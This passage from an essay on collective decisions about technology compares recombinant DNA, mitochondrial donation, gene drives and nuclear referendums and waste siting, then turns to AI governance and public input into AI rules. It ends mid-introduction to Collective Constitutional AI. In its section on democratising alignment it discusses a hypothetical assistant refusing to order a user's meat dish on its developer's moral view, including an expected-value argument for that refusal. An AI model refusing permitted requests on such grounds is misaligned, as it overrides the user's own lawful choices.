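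A threshold of 10% is also an aggregation rule, and a very permissive one, since a group that wanted to ban an experiment and a group that wanted to fund it could both have published. This records disagreement honestly, which the hurried vote in 1975 did not, but a laboratory still doesn't know whether it may do the experiment. Making Science Public adds that both meetings treated the public mainly as an audience or as a group to consult later.

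### A city asks its own citizens

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment under the new federal rules. Its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned of the plan from a local newspaper. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. The council also asked for a review board and later extended the moratorium.

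The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose the board's members in a letter to the council, published that August (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had recommended a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of scientists, but scientists were the ones in dispute, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and hadn't made up their minds. He instead appointed eight residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

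The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. None of its members had done biological research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

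In February 1977, the council voted nine to none to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance required P3 experiments to use specially weakened bacteria and banned anything more dangerous. Laboratories had to test whether their new organisms resisted common antibiotics, and each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. The city could fine violators $200 a day or close the laboratory. Harvard and MIT could decide what to study within those limits.

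The citizens reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts, but one benefit of their many evening meetings was that some opponents of the research accepted the result. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and showing sober judgement. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, had fought for a complete ban but voted for the ordinance when his proposal failed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. As far as anyone knows, neither man had changed his mind about the danger.

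The case has limits. *Cambridge Day* says the scientists in favour had the more polished argument as well as the better data, and a jury may not always be able to tell the two apart. Sullivan had told the board to consider only public health, so its question was nearly as narrow as Asilomar's. George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, told *The Harvard Crimson* that the debate was almost all about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. Cambridge's rules also applied only within the city, but a bacterium that escaped and spread would have reached neighbouring towns whose residents had no vote.

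### Parliament and the mitochondria

Britain took much longer to decide about mitochondrial donation, and its decision went further because it allowed doctors to make a change that children can inherit. Mitochondria supply cells with energy. They have 37 genes of their own, which a child gets from the mother, and faults in those genes can cause severe illness or early death. Doctors can move the main DNA from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilisation, into a donor's egg whose own main DNA they have removed. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor and nearly everything else from the parents. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

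British law forbade clinics to use altered eggs or embryos in treatment, but in 2008 Parliament let ministers propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), had expert panels review the safety evidence several times from 2011. It also ran a public consultation with workshops and an opinion survey, and found broad support. But when the government published draft rules in 2014 and invited comments, most respondents opposed them.

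Both results can be accurate, because a survey reaches people who have never thought about mitochondria, while an open consultation attracts people who care enough to write. Counting only the consultation responses would have given religious and campaigning groups a great deal of power, and counting only the survey would have treated passing opinions like deep convictions. Ministers didn't have to choose between them, because neither was binding. Both informed a debate among members of Parliament, whom voters could remove.

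In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the rules by 382 votes to 128 in a free vote. The House of Lords then voted 280 to 48 against delaying them. A clinic still needs a licence from the HFEA, which also considers each woman's case separately, asking whether her children would run a significant risk of serious disease. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight babies, all with low or undetectable levels of the faulty mitochondrial DNA.

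The decision therefore had three levels. Parliament decided for everyone whether the treatment should be legal, the regulator decides who is eligible, and each eligible woman decides whether to have it. She can refuse, adopt, or use a donor's egg in the ordinary way. One of the critics' best arguments is that ordinary egg donation also prevents the disease. Mitochondrial donation adds only a genetic tie between mother and child, and the critics doubted that this tie was worth an unknown risk to the child. Supporters answered that many people care deeply about the tie, and that the couple can judge better than a stranger how much it matters to them.

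Other critics feared that the exception would lead to wider germline editing. The government had argued that mitochondrial donation wasn't genetic modification because it left the DNA in the nucleus alone, and critics thought this definition suited the government's purposes. But British law still forbids clinics to put an embryo with edited nuclear DNA in a womb, so Parliament would have to approve any further step. Someone who believes all such changes are wrong gained nothing from the case-by-case approvals, but did get a public debate and a vote that showed who was responsible.

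### Gene drives and people who never agreed

A woman in Newcastle who dislikes the treatment can decline it, but people living where a gene drive is released can't individually opt out. Normally, a mosquito with one copy of an edited gene passes it to about half its offspring, so a rare gene stays rare unless it helps the mosquito. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

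Suppose a share *q* of the relevant chromosomes carries the drive, copying always works, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm. A mosquito then lacks the drive only if both the chromosomes it inherited lacked it, so the share in the next generation is

q′ = 1 − (1 − q)²

If the drive starts on 1% of chromosomes, it reaches 28% after five generations and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene would still be at about 1%. In 2018 researchers in London reported that a drive making female mosquitoes sterile had spread through two caged populations and wiped them out.

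Nobody had released a gene drive in the wild by the end of 2025, so nobody knows how one would spread outdoors. But a release might reduce malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Keeping gene drives in the laboratory is therefore also a collective decision, made without the consent of the children who die of malaria.

People still disagree about who should decide. The research project Target Malaria worked for years in Burkina Faso, and got a permit from the national biosafety agency before it released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. It also sought the agreement of villages as a whole, because requiring every villager's consent would have let one person stop the work. Critics objected that foreign funders were experimenting on Africans, and questioned how well villagers could understand what they were agreeing to. In August 2025 the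 government suspended the project, even though the villages had agreed. Mosquitoes with a working gene drive could also cross into countries that had no part in the villages' decision or the government's.

In 2018 the members of the international Convention on Biological Diversity urged caution with gene drives and said that developers should, where appropriate, seek the consent or approval of local communities that might be affected. Seeking consent leaves most of the dispute unresolved, because the communities may disagree with one another. If nine villages want to get rid of their mosquitoes and the tenth does not, each side can say that the other is imposing its choice.

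Engineers may be able to reduce the number of people affected by a release of gene-drive mosquitoes. Some are designing gene drives that die out after a number of generations. A district could then decide for itself with less risk of deciding for a continent, and could stop the releases if it changed its mind. This seems more promising than looking for a procedure that could win the consent of everyone affected.

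### Choices that add up

The British rules for mitochondrial donation rest on the assumption that once Parliament has set the limits, one family's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Critics of embryo selection doubt this. Clinics can test several embryos from one couple and implant the one with the most promising genes. Suppose a couple picks the embryo likely to grow tallest, and their son gains three centimetres and some advantage in life. If every couple does the same, the children are all three centimetres taller and none has an advantage, but every mother has been through fertility treatment. A couple who opted out would have to accept a son shorter than his classmates.

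Selection can also harm people who are already alive. If most parents select against inherited deafness, fewer deaf children will be born, and schools that teach sign language may close for lack of pupils. The parents may each have had a good reason for their choice, and none of them intended to close a school.

Sex selection shows that parents' private decisions can affect other families' children. As ultrasound made it easy to learn the sex of a fetus, many South Korean couples who wanted a son aborted female fetuses. By 1990, the country recorded about 116 newborn boys for every 100 girls; the normal number is about 105. Many of those boys later had trouble finding a wife, including some whose parents had wanted a child of either sex.

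Liberals reply that somebody has to decide, and that if parents don't, the state usually will. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people with the aim of improving the population. In the same book as his answer to Sen, Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" where parents choose for themselves. He thought its great virtue was that no central authority would decide what future people are like, though he allowed that a government might still require a certain ratio of boys to girls. Liberals can add that other private choices also have large effects. Schools also close when people marry later, for example, but few would want a law about when to marry.

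They also point out that society can often repair the damage without taking away the choice, for example by paying for a school with eleven pupils. South Korea banned doctors from revealing the sex of a fetus in 1987, but the sex ratio at birth kept rising for several years. It had returned close to normal by the late 2000s, probably more because the preference for sons declined than because of the ban.

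The liberal reply is strongest where the social harm is vague or society can pay to prevent it, and weakest where one person's gain is another's loss, as with height. Even there, a legislature can ban one kind of selection and leave the rest to parents. British clinics may test embryos for serious inherited conditions on the regulator's approved list, but may not select embryos by sex for non-medical reasons. The public, through Parliament and the regulator, decides which conditions are on the list, and parents choose which of them to test for.

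### How far the comparison with AI holds

The organisers of the 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles borrowed the place, the invitation list and the name from the biologists' 1975 conference. Blue and Hogan argue that they also repeated that conference's weakness by letting the people who make a technology define the terms of the public debate about it. The biologists had stopped their work before they met to decide how to restart it. In AI, the principles came first, and the Future of Life Institute didn't ask for a six-month pause until March 2023. The leading companies didn't adopt it.

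Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports one explanation from Berg, that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were in public institutions and could speak freely, while most AI scientists work for private companies. The NIH could also enforce its rules by withholding grants, but companies that fund their own research don't depend on those grants. Biologists themselves had given up on the original model by 2000, when a meeting that included many of the 1975 organisers concluded that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made it unsuitable, according to Blue and Hogan. In February 2025 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a session on Asilomar's legacy that discussed who is included in conversations about AI, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about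 Asilomar’s legacy* (2025).

Drug regulation is a more practical model than a conference. A company tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then often on thousands, and a regulator decides whether it can be sold to treat a particular disease. A doctor and a patient then decide whether to use it.

Testing in stages carries over well to AI. A city could try a triage system on old hospital records, then let it make recommendations that staff compare with their own, then use it on one ward, and only then let it order the queue for everyone. The city could stop at any stage. As at Asilomar, the rules could start strict and loosen as evidence came in.

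The distinction between permitting something and using it also applies to AI. Parliament's decision to allow mitochondrial donation didn't oblige any woman to have it, and a rule allowing companion chatbots wouldn't oblige anyone to talk to one. The more a system's effects are limited to its user, as with the sickle-cell treatment, the more its regulator can leave to that user once the system is reasonably safe. A triage system is more like the mosquito, because a patient who rejects it still has to wait in the queue it sets.

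Other parts of the model depend on facts about biology. Regulators had years to learn whether weakened bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, and the bacteria changed little in that time. A company can replace an AI model within months, so a three-year study of a system might finish after everyone has stopped using it.

A medicine is also a more clearly defined product than a general AI assistant. Every pack of a licensed pill contains the same compound, approved for specific uses. A general assistant may plan a diet for one person and help another invent data for 500 patients, and its developer can change how it handles both tasks overnight. A regulator could approve particular uses, such as triage, and require a new test after each important change. But it couldn't list every use in advance, so it would also have to examine how the developer tests and monitors the system.

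Trained people have usually carried out biotechnology. The HFEA can inspect one clinic in Newcastle, and Cambridge could close a laboratory. Millions of people with no licence use chatbots, and no regulator could inspect them all. Publishing a model's weights is like releasing a gene drive because nobody can recall the copies. Unlike a gene drive, weights spread only when people choose to download them, but a person defrauded with the model has no more choice than a villager living where gene-drive mosquitoes are released.

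A drug trial also starts from an agreed measure of success. Doctors may disagree about side effects, but everyone in a cancer trial wants the patients to live longer. Even a careful trial of the city's triage system could find that "sickest first" saves more lives while "longest wait first" leaves fewer people in pain for a year. Supporters of each rule could accept all the results and still disagree about which rule to use.

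## What decisions about nuclear energy show

A household can't opt out of a nuclear power station the way a woman can decline a fertility treatment. The grid mixes the station's electricity with electricity from other sources, so a household on a "green" tariff changes where its money goes but not which electricity it uses. Fallout from a serious accident reaches people who opposed the station as well as those who wanted it. The spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most of the people who will live near it haven't been born yet. The household can put solar panels on its roof or move away, but it has few other choices.

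Refusing to build a nuclear power station is also a collective decision, because the country then burns more coal or gas, builds more wind farms or uses less electricity, and everybody lives with the results.

Nuclear weapons use some of the same materials as nuclear power, but they are a separate subject because governments developed them in secret, for war, and citizens had very little say. Power stations have customers, neighbours and civilian regulators, and several democracies have let the public vote on nuclear power.

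### A finished plant and a yes-or-no question

Austria began building its first nuclear power station in 1972, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Protests grew during construction. According to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, a text from the House of Austrian History (hdgö), the conservative People's Party withdrew its support in 1977. The Social Democratic government still backed the plant, and its party's youth organisation proposed a referendum.

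On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted No and 49.53% voted Yes, a difference of 30,068 votes on a turnout of 64%. The plant was ready to operate but never started. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The page *After the referendum* on the plant's website gives the total cost as 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. The electricity companies later built a coal-fired station nearby.

With only two options, majority voting can't produce the cycles that Condorcet described, but the result was still hard to interpret. The ballot asked about a law permitting the peaceful use of nuclear power, and in particular the start-up of the Zwentendorf plant. Someone who accepted this plant but wanted no others couldn't express both opinions with a single yes or no.

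The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, complicated the question further by announcing that he would resign if No won. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, describes a campaign that indirectly became a contest between government and opposition. Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 520 want the plant. If 30 of those 520 vote No to get rid of the chancellor, the plant loses by 510 to 490, although most voters want it. (Kreisky didn't resign, and his party won the next election.)

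The anti-nuclear group PLAGE thinks the chancellor's threat had the opposite effect. PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* cites a 1980 poll of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% still opposed the plant, but 51.4% of those certain to vote in a second referendum supported it. Opponents were more likely to say they might stay at home, and the polling institute thought most of these potential abstainers were Social Democrats who would rather not vote at all than vote against their party. The poll shows that the majority of the public and the majority of those who turn out to vote can be on opposite sides, although it was taken too late to show what moved people in 1978.

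In February 1979, the Swiss voted 51.2% to 48.8% against an initiative that would have required nearby residents' approval for new nuclear plants. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, reports a survey in which about 15% of No voters thought they had voted against nuclear plants, rather than against restricting them. If the survey was accurate and Yes voters made no similar mistake, about 56% of voters supported the initiative. It would still have needed a majority of the cantons, most of which rejected it.

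Austria's close vote didn't end the argument either. In *Austria*, Müller describes how attempts to reverse the policy continued for a decade and stopped after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Opposition to nuclear power has since become part of how Austrians see their country. *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* attributes that consensus mostly to political parties and organised business and labour, and less to the protest movement. A designer who surveyed Austrians today would find a clear preference, but that preference is partly a result of the decision it might seem to justify.

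### Three options, two of them alike

Sweden voted in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It had six reactors running, four more ready for fuel and two under construction. Voters had three options:

| Option | Main supporters | Policy | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conservatives | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out | 18.9% |
| 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with public ownership and more energy saving | 39.1% |
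| 3 | Centre Party and Communists | No expansion, and close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | – | – | 3.3% |

Observers soon disagreed about what the Swedes had decided. Twelve days after the vote, the CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum for the US Treasury, reported that voters had accepted an expansion of nuclear power by 58% to 39%. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* also described a clear majority for the nuclear side. In *Summary of the Swedish nuclear power referendum*, Abrahamson and Johansson (1980) called such reports wrong. On their reading, Sweden would build no more plants and would shut down all its plants within about 25 years.

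The ballot papers support both the claim that 58% voted for more nuclear power and the claim that nearly 97% voted to end it. Options 1 and 2 allowed Sweden to double the number of reactors in use, but only by starting reactors that were already built or under construction, and both promised to close all reactors eventually.

All the options in the referendum were ways of abolishing nuclear power, and none would have kept it permanently. *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2013) reports that about 30% of Swedes at the time wanted to use nuclear power in the long term, while 66% wanted to abolish it.

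Two of the options were similar for tactical reasons. According to Holmberg and Hedberg, the Social Democrats and the Conservatives didn't want to campaign for the same option, and thought it helpful to have two "pro-nuclear" options against one "anti-nuclear" one. Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, accuses the Social Democrats of adding a second slow phase-out option to split the vote.

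Splitting a side's vote usually hurts that side. Under a rule that adopted the option with the most votes, Sweden's quick phase-out would have won if about 11,000 of the nearly 4.8 million voters had switched to it from option 2. The tactic was safe for the parties that designed the ballots only because most people added options 1 and 2 together afterwards. It may have worked by giving Social Democrats with doubts about nuclear power something to vote for that the Conservatives did not support.

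The parties also shaped what people wanted. Holmberg and Hedberg report that 75% of voters chose an option that their own party supported. Of the people who changed their minds between the autumn of 1979 and the referendum, about 80% moved towards their party's position. Some Social Democrats who had opposed nuclear power voted for option 2 and went back to opposing nuclear power after the campaign. The parties competing in the referendum had therefore helped to form the preferences that an aggregation rule would use as inputs.

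Parliament decided that all reactors should close by 2010. Meanwhile, Sweden started the new ones. It dropped the deadline in 1997 and closed the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005. By then most Swedes opposed the closures, and support for a phase-out had fallen from 57% in 1998 to 33% in 2005. In 2010, the original deadline, parliament abolished the phase-out plan.

The referendum had some use, although the CIA concluded within days that it had failed to remove nuclear power from politics. In the 1979 election, 26% of voters named nuclear power as the most important issue, but in the elections from 1982 to 2002 only 1% to 3% named nuclear or energy issues. Many people seem to have accepted that the country had decided, even if they disagreed about what it had decided.

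The timing of such votes matters a great deal. After Chernobyl, Swedish opinion moved 10 to 20 percentage points against nuclear power, and most of the change faded within a year or two. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, it moved about 20 points, but only 5 of those remained two months later. A reactor may run for forty years or more, so following opinion in the week after an accident would let a temporary fear influence policy for decades. Ignoring that opinion, however, could mean ignoring something people had just learned. A developer who surveys the public about AI during a scandal faces the same problem.

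### What a village will accept for money

Every country with nuclear reactors has to store the waste somewhere. The benefits of nuclear power are spread across the country, but the risk is concentrated near the storage site, so the standard economic remedy is to pay the people who live nearby. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested whether payment makes residents more willing to accept a site.

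In 1993 they surveyed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for storing low- and medium-level nuclear waste. They first asked whether people would accept the facility if experts had examined the proposal and parliament had chosen their community, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the community a yearly sum. The sum they named was about $2,200, $4,400 or $6,500, depending on the respondent. Acceptance fell to 24.6%.

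About 80 of the 305 people appear to have been willing to take the waste for nothing but not for $2,200 a year. This would make no sense if consent were only a matter of price, because someone willing to take the waste for nothing should also be willing to take it for money.

To test whether people were holding out for more money, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee raised the offer for those who had refused, and only one person changed their answer. Few respondents said they took a generous payment as a sign that the store was more dangerous than officials admitted. The economists concluded that money had crowded out a sense of civic duty. A villager who thinks "the waste has to go somewhere, and we use the electricity too" is judging as one of Sagoff's citizens. The offer of money encourages her to judge as a consumer, and $2,200 may seem poor payment for a risk she had been ready to take as a duty.

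The study has limits. Nobody received any money, and hearing about payment only after giving a first answer may make it sound like a bribe. Wolfenschiessen later voted to host a store under a deal that included payments to the community, so payments can coexist with consent. But the survey undermines the assumption that people who take the money agree, or that people who refuse it were offered too little. If a city offered patients at the back of its hospital queue £500 each, the number who took it wouldn't show whether they thought the queue was fair.

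### A veto that counts

The village consented, but voters in the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, refused permission narrowly in 1995 and more clearly in 2002. Parliament then passed a law that took the veto away from the cantons. Korinek and Balwit's nested spheres are difficult to apply in practice because each sphere, in this case the village, the canton and the nation, can claim that the decision belongs to it.

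Finland settled that question first. Under a 1987 law, the council of the municipality where a company wants to put nuclear waste has an absolute veto. The waste company Posiva investigated four places and in 1999 applied to build a repository at Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour, and parliament approved the project by 159 to 3 in 2001. Posiva dug the repository, called Onkalo, more than 400 metres into the bedrock.

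The United States started with a broader search too, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. Nevada's governor used the state's right to object in 2002, but Congress overrode him by simple majorities. The state kept fighting the project in court and in Washington, and the Obama administration abandoned it after the government had spent roughly $15 billion. The spent fuel is still in dozens of states, mostly at the power stations that produced it.

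A real veto probably helps to produce consent, since a council that can say no at the end has less reason to obstruct from the beginning. Sweden gave the municipality of Östhammar a similar though less absolute veto, and its council approved a repository in 2020. But Eurajoki and Östhammar both had reactors already, and their residents knew the industry. Many worked in it. Posiva also agreed to rent an old manor house from Eurajoki and lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly. Nevadans were dealing with waste from power stations elsewhere, and they might well have rejected a repository even under Finland's law.

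A local veto also has drawbacks. If every municipality refuses, the waste stays in pools and casks beside the reactors, and the people living nearby never agreed to store it for a century. Eurajoki's councillors represented only a few thousand of the people who will live above Onkalo over the next hundred thousand years.

### Does the technology choose the government?

Long disputes over siting may suggest that large technologies need a strong central authority to push them through. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which distinguishes two ways technology can be political.

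One way a technology can be political is that somebody designs it to serve a social purpose. Winner's example was Robert Moses, who built parkways on Long Island with bridges too low for buses. Winner said this kept poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed the story, partly because the parkways banned buses anyway.

Winner also argued that a technology may suit some kinds of authority better than others, whoever designs it. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which he thought demanded a rigid chain of command. He argued more cautiously that nuclear power suits central control because it needs large capital, specialists and guards. A government that used plutonium as ordinary fuel might also feel obliged to watch its citizens closely in case someone stole it. Advocates of solar power hoped that it would suit smaller, more democratic communities.

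Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, apply this to AI. They take from Winner the warning that people with a powerful tool may adapt their ends to it, and that a technology can give rise to certain forms of social organisation. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI's need for large datasets and computing power favours centralised political authority, and also a contrasting view by Andrew Trask. They conclude that technologists should consider early on which values a design would favour and whether to build it at all, before earlier choices make it expensive to change course. Austria asked its citizens in 1978, after it had paid for the plant, so their "No" cost much more than it would have in 1971.

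Olkiluoto and Yucca Mountain count against the stronger versions of Winner's argument, because their technology made central authority convenient but not necessary. Both projects involved much the same material and similar engineering, but Finnish law gave a small council the power to stop one of them, while American law let Congress overrule a state.

AI seems to favor both centralization and decentralization. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that production tends to concentrate in a few companies while use spreads quickly. Training a leading model requires heavy spending on chips and electricity, which supports Harari's view. But once a company publishes the weights, there may be no central or local authority that can enforce a decision about the model.

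### What researchers take from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and deterrence. Lessons from power stations appear mainly in works on domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds these works fairly optimistic.

Wasil and others propose "affirmative safety", which requires the developer to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous. American nuclear regulators, for example, have used a goal of keeping the chance of core damage at a given reactor below 1 in 10,000 per year. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were exactly at that limit, one core would be damaged about every 23 years on average.

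Engineers estimate the risk by working out how pumps, valves and power supplies could fail together. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model, so a developer's estimate of its risk would be much less reliable. Engineering also can't settle whether one damaged core every 23 years is acceptable. People who live near reactors, people who breathe coal smoke and people who want cheap electricity may all disagree, so setting the limit is itself a collective decision.

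Other works in Hatz's review recommend a single outside regulator with technical expertise, checks from development through to use, and a predefined list of incidents that companies must report. Trout looks at liability. Nuclear law often makes the operator responsible for an accident even if a supplier caused it, requires insurance and caps the total the operator has to pay. Victims then know whom to sue, and the operator can get insurance. But victims or taxpayers bear any damage above the cap, which amounts to a public subsidy for taking the risk.

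The differences that these researchers stress would weaken several of the lessons:

- **Materials.** Fission needs rare materials and complicated plants, as Makrehchi notes, whereas AI models spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights.
- **People.** Governments controlled early nuclear work, while private companies lead in AI and many other groups develop it. Inspectors can visit every power reactor in the world, but not every user of a chatbot.
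- **Purpose.** A power station makes electricity, while a general assistant has no single use, so a vote for or against AI as a whole would mean even less than Sweden's vote on nuclear power.

Researchers who accept these objections often focus on controlling hardware instead of software. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and a government could track them somewhat as it tracks uranium. Hatz reports that Sastry and others, who develop this idea, also see its limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little about a model whose weights are already public.

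Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy remains useful despite the differences, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and shows what would fail. This is right, but knowing which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI does little to narrow down the policies that might.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In the most famous proposal of this kind, the leaders of OpenAI suggested in 2023 an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful future systems. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration using measurements, seals and cameras. The agency also publishes safety standards, but national regulators license the power stations.

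Supporters want an AI agency to set standards, do technical research, check compliance and help countries share the benefits, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Hatz finds that most analyses of the idea also emphasise its problems. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and North Korea expelled its inspectors. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than international bodies usually can. Makrehchi similarly thinks traditional treaties may be too slow. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima.

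Fairness is also a problem, because the countries that already have advanced AI would probably write the rules. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and others think the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. A country that hasn't yet trained a powerful model could see a rule against training more powerful ones in much the same way.

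Some of these problems may be manageable. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones if governments focused on chips and prepared the verification methods in time. Others would divide the work among several institutions, modelled on the IAEA and on bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics. This seems more realistic than a single agency, because checking a data centre and investigating an accident require different skills.

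Even a successful AI counterpart to the IAEA would leave most collective decisions about AI to others. IAEA inspectors can establish whether fuel is missing because member states have agreed on what counts as missing. The agency was never responsible for deciding whether Austria should start the Zwentendorf plant or whether Eurajoki should accept nuclear waste. An AI agency might count chips and test models for dangerous abilities, but it would have no more right than the IAEA to decide for the people who live with the result, such as patients on a city's hospital waiting list.

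## Public procedures for deciding how AI systems behave

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the driverless car surveys, thinks that having a person supervise an AI system is not enough when the system affects a whole society. A pilot watching an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares, landing safely. An expert can check that a hospital's triage system follows its rules, but residents disagree about what the rules should be. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argued that society also has to decide how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and who benefits and who is made worse off.

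A speed limit of zero would prevent every road death, but people also want to travel, so governments look for a limit that the public will tolerate. Voters can remove a government that chooses very badly. They do not elect AI companies, but asking the public how AI systems should behave is one way to give a company's rules some of the authority that a speed limit has.

### When a developer's rules coerce people

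*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines who should choose an AI system's rules. In its example, a man's AI assistant refuses to order meat because its developer thinks that eating animals is wrong. Experts in ethics choose the rules under what the paper calls an epistocratic approach, while the people affected choose them under a democratic one. Either approach can use RLHF or a written constitution, because these are ways of building rules into a system after someone has chosen them.

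The democratic argument starts from disagreement. If the developer could prove that eating meat is wrong, the proof would justify the refusal. Nobody has such a proof, and reasonable people disagree even about whether moral questions have right answers. The developer therefore seems to be forcing an opinion on the man. If he had had a say in the rule, a fair procedure might supply the justification that no proof can. Steingrüber and Baum identify four premises that this argument needs:

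1. A developer can coerce users through the rules it gives a system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Experts, left to themselves, can neither prevent the coercion nor justify it.

They find difficulties with all four. Control over someone's tools can certainly be coercive, as when an abusive husband controls his wife's bank account. But as with the dieter whose assistant refuses to give her a dangerous plan, much depends on whether the user can switch to another assistant. A user who can switch is no more coerced than a shopper who can't buy meat at a vegan supermarket. Experts could then prevent coercion without consulting anyone, by ensuring that people can always choose between assistants with different rules.

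Experts may be able to justify a rule while admitting that they could be wrong. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose choosing the action with the best expected moral score. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to order him a meat dish, and an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong. She scores ordering the dish at −100 if eating meat is wrong, refusing at −10 if it isn't, and the other two outcomes at 0. Ordering then has an expected score of −20 and refusing has −8, so the assistant should refuse, even though she thinks eating meat is probably fine. The man could reasonably ask why the assistant should use her estimates to decide whether to order his dinner.

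Democratic procedures need justifying too. Giving everyone an equal vote assumes that everyone should count equally, and someone may reject that. People may also agree on too little to determine how a system should behave. They agree that an assistant shouldn't help a poisoner, but this doesn't settle how it should handle requests involving meat. Someone has to add further rules, and those who reject them can again complain of coercion.

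Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some uses of AI probably need both expert judgement and public participation, along with safeguards against monopolies and against systems that all have the same values. That seems right for assistants, but their argument is mainly about users, who can often switch to another system. A patient in the hospital queue isn't the triage system's user and can't join another queue, so he has a stronger claim to a say than the meat-eater does.

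### Might the public also choose better?

There are also practical reasons to ask people. They usually know their own interests better than an expert does, though Steingrüber and Baum point out that voters sometimes seem to choose against those interests. Another reason is Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has a right answer and each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

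If each voter has only a 40% chance, however, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires voters to be independent, which they aren't if they all get their information from the same newspaper. Experts can use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. Finally, the theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with an argument for democracy based on doubt about right answers.

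The theorem, like the pooling of raters' judgements, suits questions of fact, such as whether a patient with a certain heart rhythm can safely wait a week. Doctors are more likely than bus drivers to know the answer. But a bus driver has as good a claim as a doctor to be heard on how much a year of pain should count against a small risk of death.

Designers can start from values that most people already share, but those values may not settle how an AI system should behave. John Nelson's *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Over 90% supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion and gender equality, and over 80% supported privacy, access to health care and the protection of minority interests. Nelson thinks such "public values" are a good checklist for new technologies, but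 notes that people who all support fairness disagree vehemently about what is fair in practice. Supporters of "sickest first" and "longest wait first" would both say they support fairness, so a designer has to ask them a more specific question.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to let the public write a model's constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they did it:

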